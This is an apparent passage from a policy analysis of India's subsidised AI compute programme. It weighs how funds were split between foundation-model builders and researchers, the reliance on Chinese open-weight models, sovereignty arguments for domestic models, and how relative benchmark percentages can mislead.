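The harder criticism is that the subsidised models may not serve their purpose. An open-weight Chinese model on Indian servers keeps users' data in India, and nobody abroad can switch it off. But its users still depend on a Chinese company for the next version, and they usually can't inspect its training text. If Indian customers who can choose freely on Token Factory mostly choose DeepSeek, the subsidised models have not yet met the need that justified the subsidy. Sarvam could show whether they do by publishing each model's share of the tokens it sells.

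According to Kumar, India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. This may be why the company went ahead, since selling some of those tokens from Indian data centres is already a business, while a trillion-parameter Indian model is still only planned.

### Does picking champions build an industry?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think the row over Chinese models misses the bigger problem. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, they accept that funding foundation models is a legitimate national priority. But they object to a committee giving most of a scarce resource to a few companies, when an industry also needs firms that make chips, software libraries, data services and security products.

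The news site ThePrint analysed 304 approvals for subsidised computing granted up to 8 October. Sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models accounted for ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion committed, or 83%. Government bodies and state-owned companies got 12.5%. Researchers and students got 0.8%, and some of them received a subsidy of ₹18, less than a third of the IndiaAI Mission's price for one GPU-hour.

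Pre-training uses far more computing than almost anything else in AI, so model builders would dominate any programme that paid for GPUs by the hour. That makes the 83% less damning, but the 0.8% is much harder to defend. A research student can test an idea about tokenisers or training methods on a handful of GPUs, and the next Chariot would hire such students.

Sachdeva also notes that established start-ups and big institutions with technical capacity have done best in the selection, and worries that smaller organisations outside the main cities may find it hard to compete. The government hasn't published where the applicants came from, so this remains a suspicion. There is also little public information about whether anyone uses the models once they are on AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing them.

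The state may recover some of its money. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government could acquire shares through convertible instruments tied to the computing subsidy. A 1% to 2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion. The Press Information Bureau listed ₹246.7 crore in support for Sarvam, or about $31 million at the Carnegie Endowment's exchange rate. Taxpayers could make a profit if the company keeps growing. No report mentions a similar arrangement for Chariot.

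### Language, control and skills

Supporters first argue that foreign companies won't serve every Indian language. A specialist at the think tank Artha Global defends Sarvam's focus for this reason in 凤凰网's *印度AI公司：我们优势很大，有能力赶上中美* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Raghavan says almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language.

This is a good argument for models in Santali or Bodo, where the commercial case is weak. It is less convincing for the ten languages that Chariot's speech model covers, which have large markets. Raghavan concedes that foreign models have improved in Indian languages, and Evon shows that a company can get a usable model for eight of the ten by adapting an American one. On language alone, EKA-1 and Param2, which each cover 22 languages, have a better claim to public money than Chariot-1.

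Control is a stronger argument for domestic models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that officials want defence and other critical sectors to use Indian models, and may tell some government departments to avoid foreign ones completely. *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion article in China's Global Times, cites a think tank's view that American export controls on Anthropic's new models have made India doubt Washington's reliability. Lan works at a Chinese research institute and has reason to stress the point, but the worry makes sense for any country that buys AI as a service.

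Indian models still run on imported chips, as critics point out, and India can't build a large new model without them. But a GPU already in an Indian data centre would normally keep working after an export ban, while access to a model on a server in California can end overnight. Small models that run offline, such as Chariot's two smaller versions and Dhīr, would also be a sensible choice for a military unit, whoever made the chips.

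An official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or say how their capacity was measured, so the figure does not help officials choose which Indian model to buy. Percentages of this kind also make the weaker model look better than it is, because they obscure the number of mistakes, which is what matters to a department that wants to process pension claims. If the best model scores 90% on a test and an Indian one scores 72%, the Indian model has reached 80% of the best model's score but makes 28 mistakes in every 100 questions instead of ten.

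The argument that Chariot-1 builds skills doesn't depend on it outperforming other models. Lan sees the main value of the launch in the complete process of pre-training from scratch, the focus on voice and many languages, and cheap computing for start-ups, more than in the number of parameters. People who have done a full training run can do the next one better and take that knowledge to another company.

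That benefit spreads much faster when a company publishes what it learned. Gnani described the mistake that ruined its vocabulary training and the reward that led its model to stop answering in Hindi, so other Indian teams can avoid both. Chariot's three training methods are at least as interesting, but the ministry calls only IndicShift open-source, so other teams have little to learn from so far.
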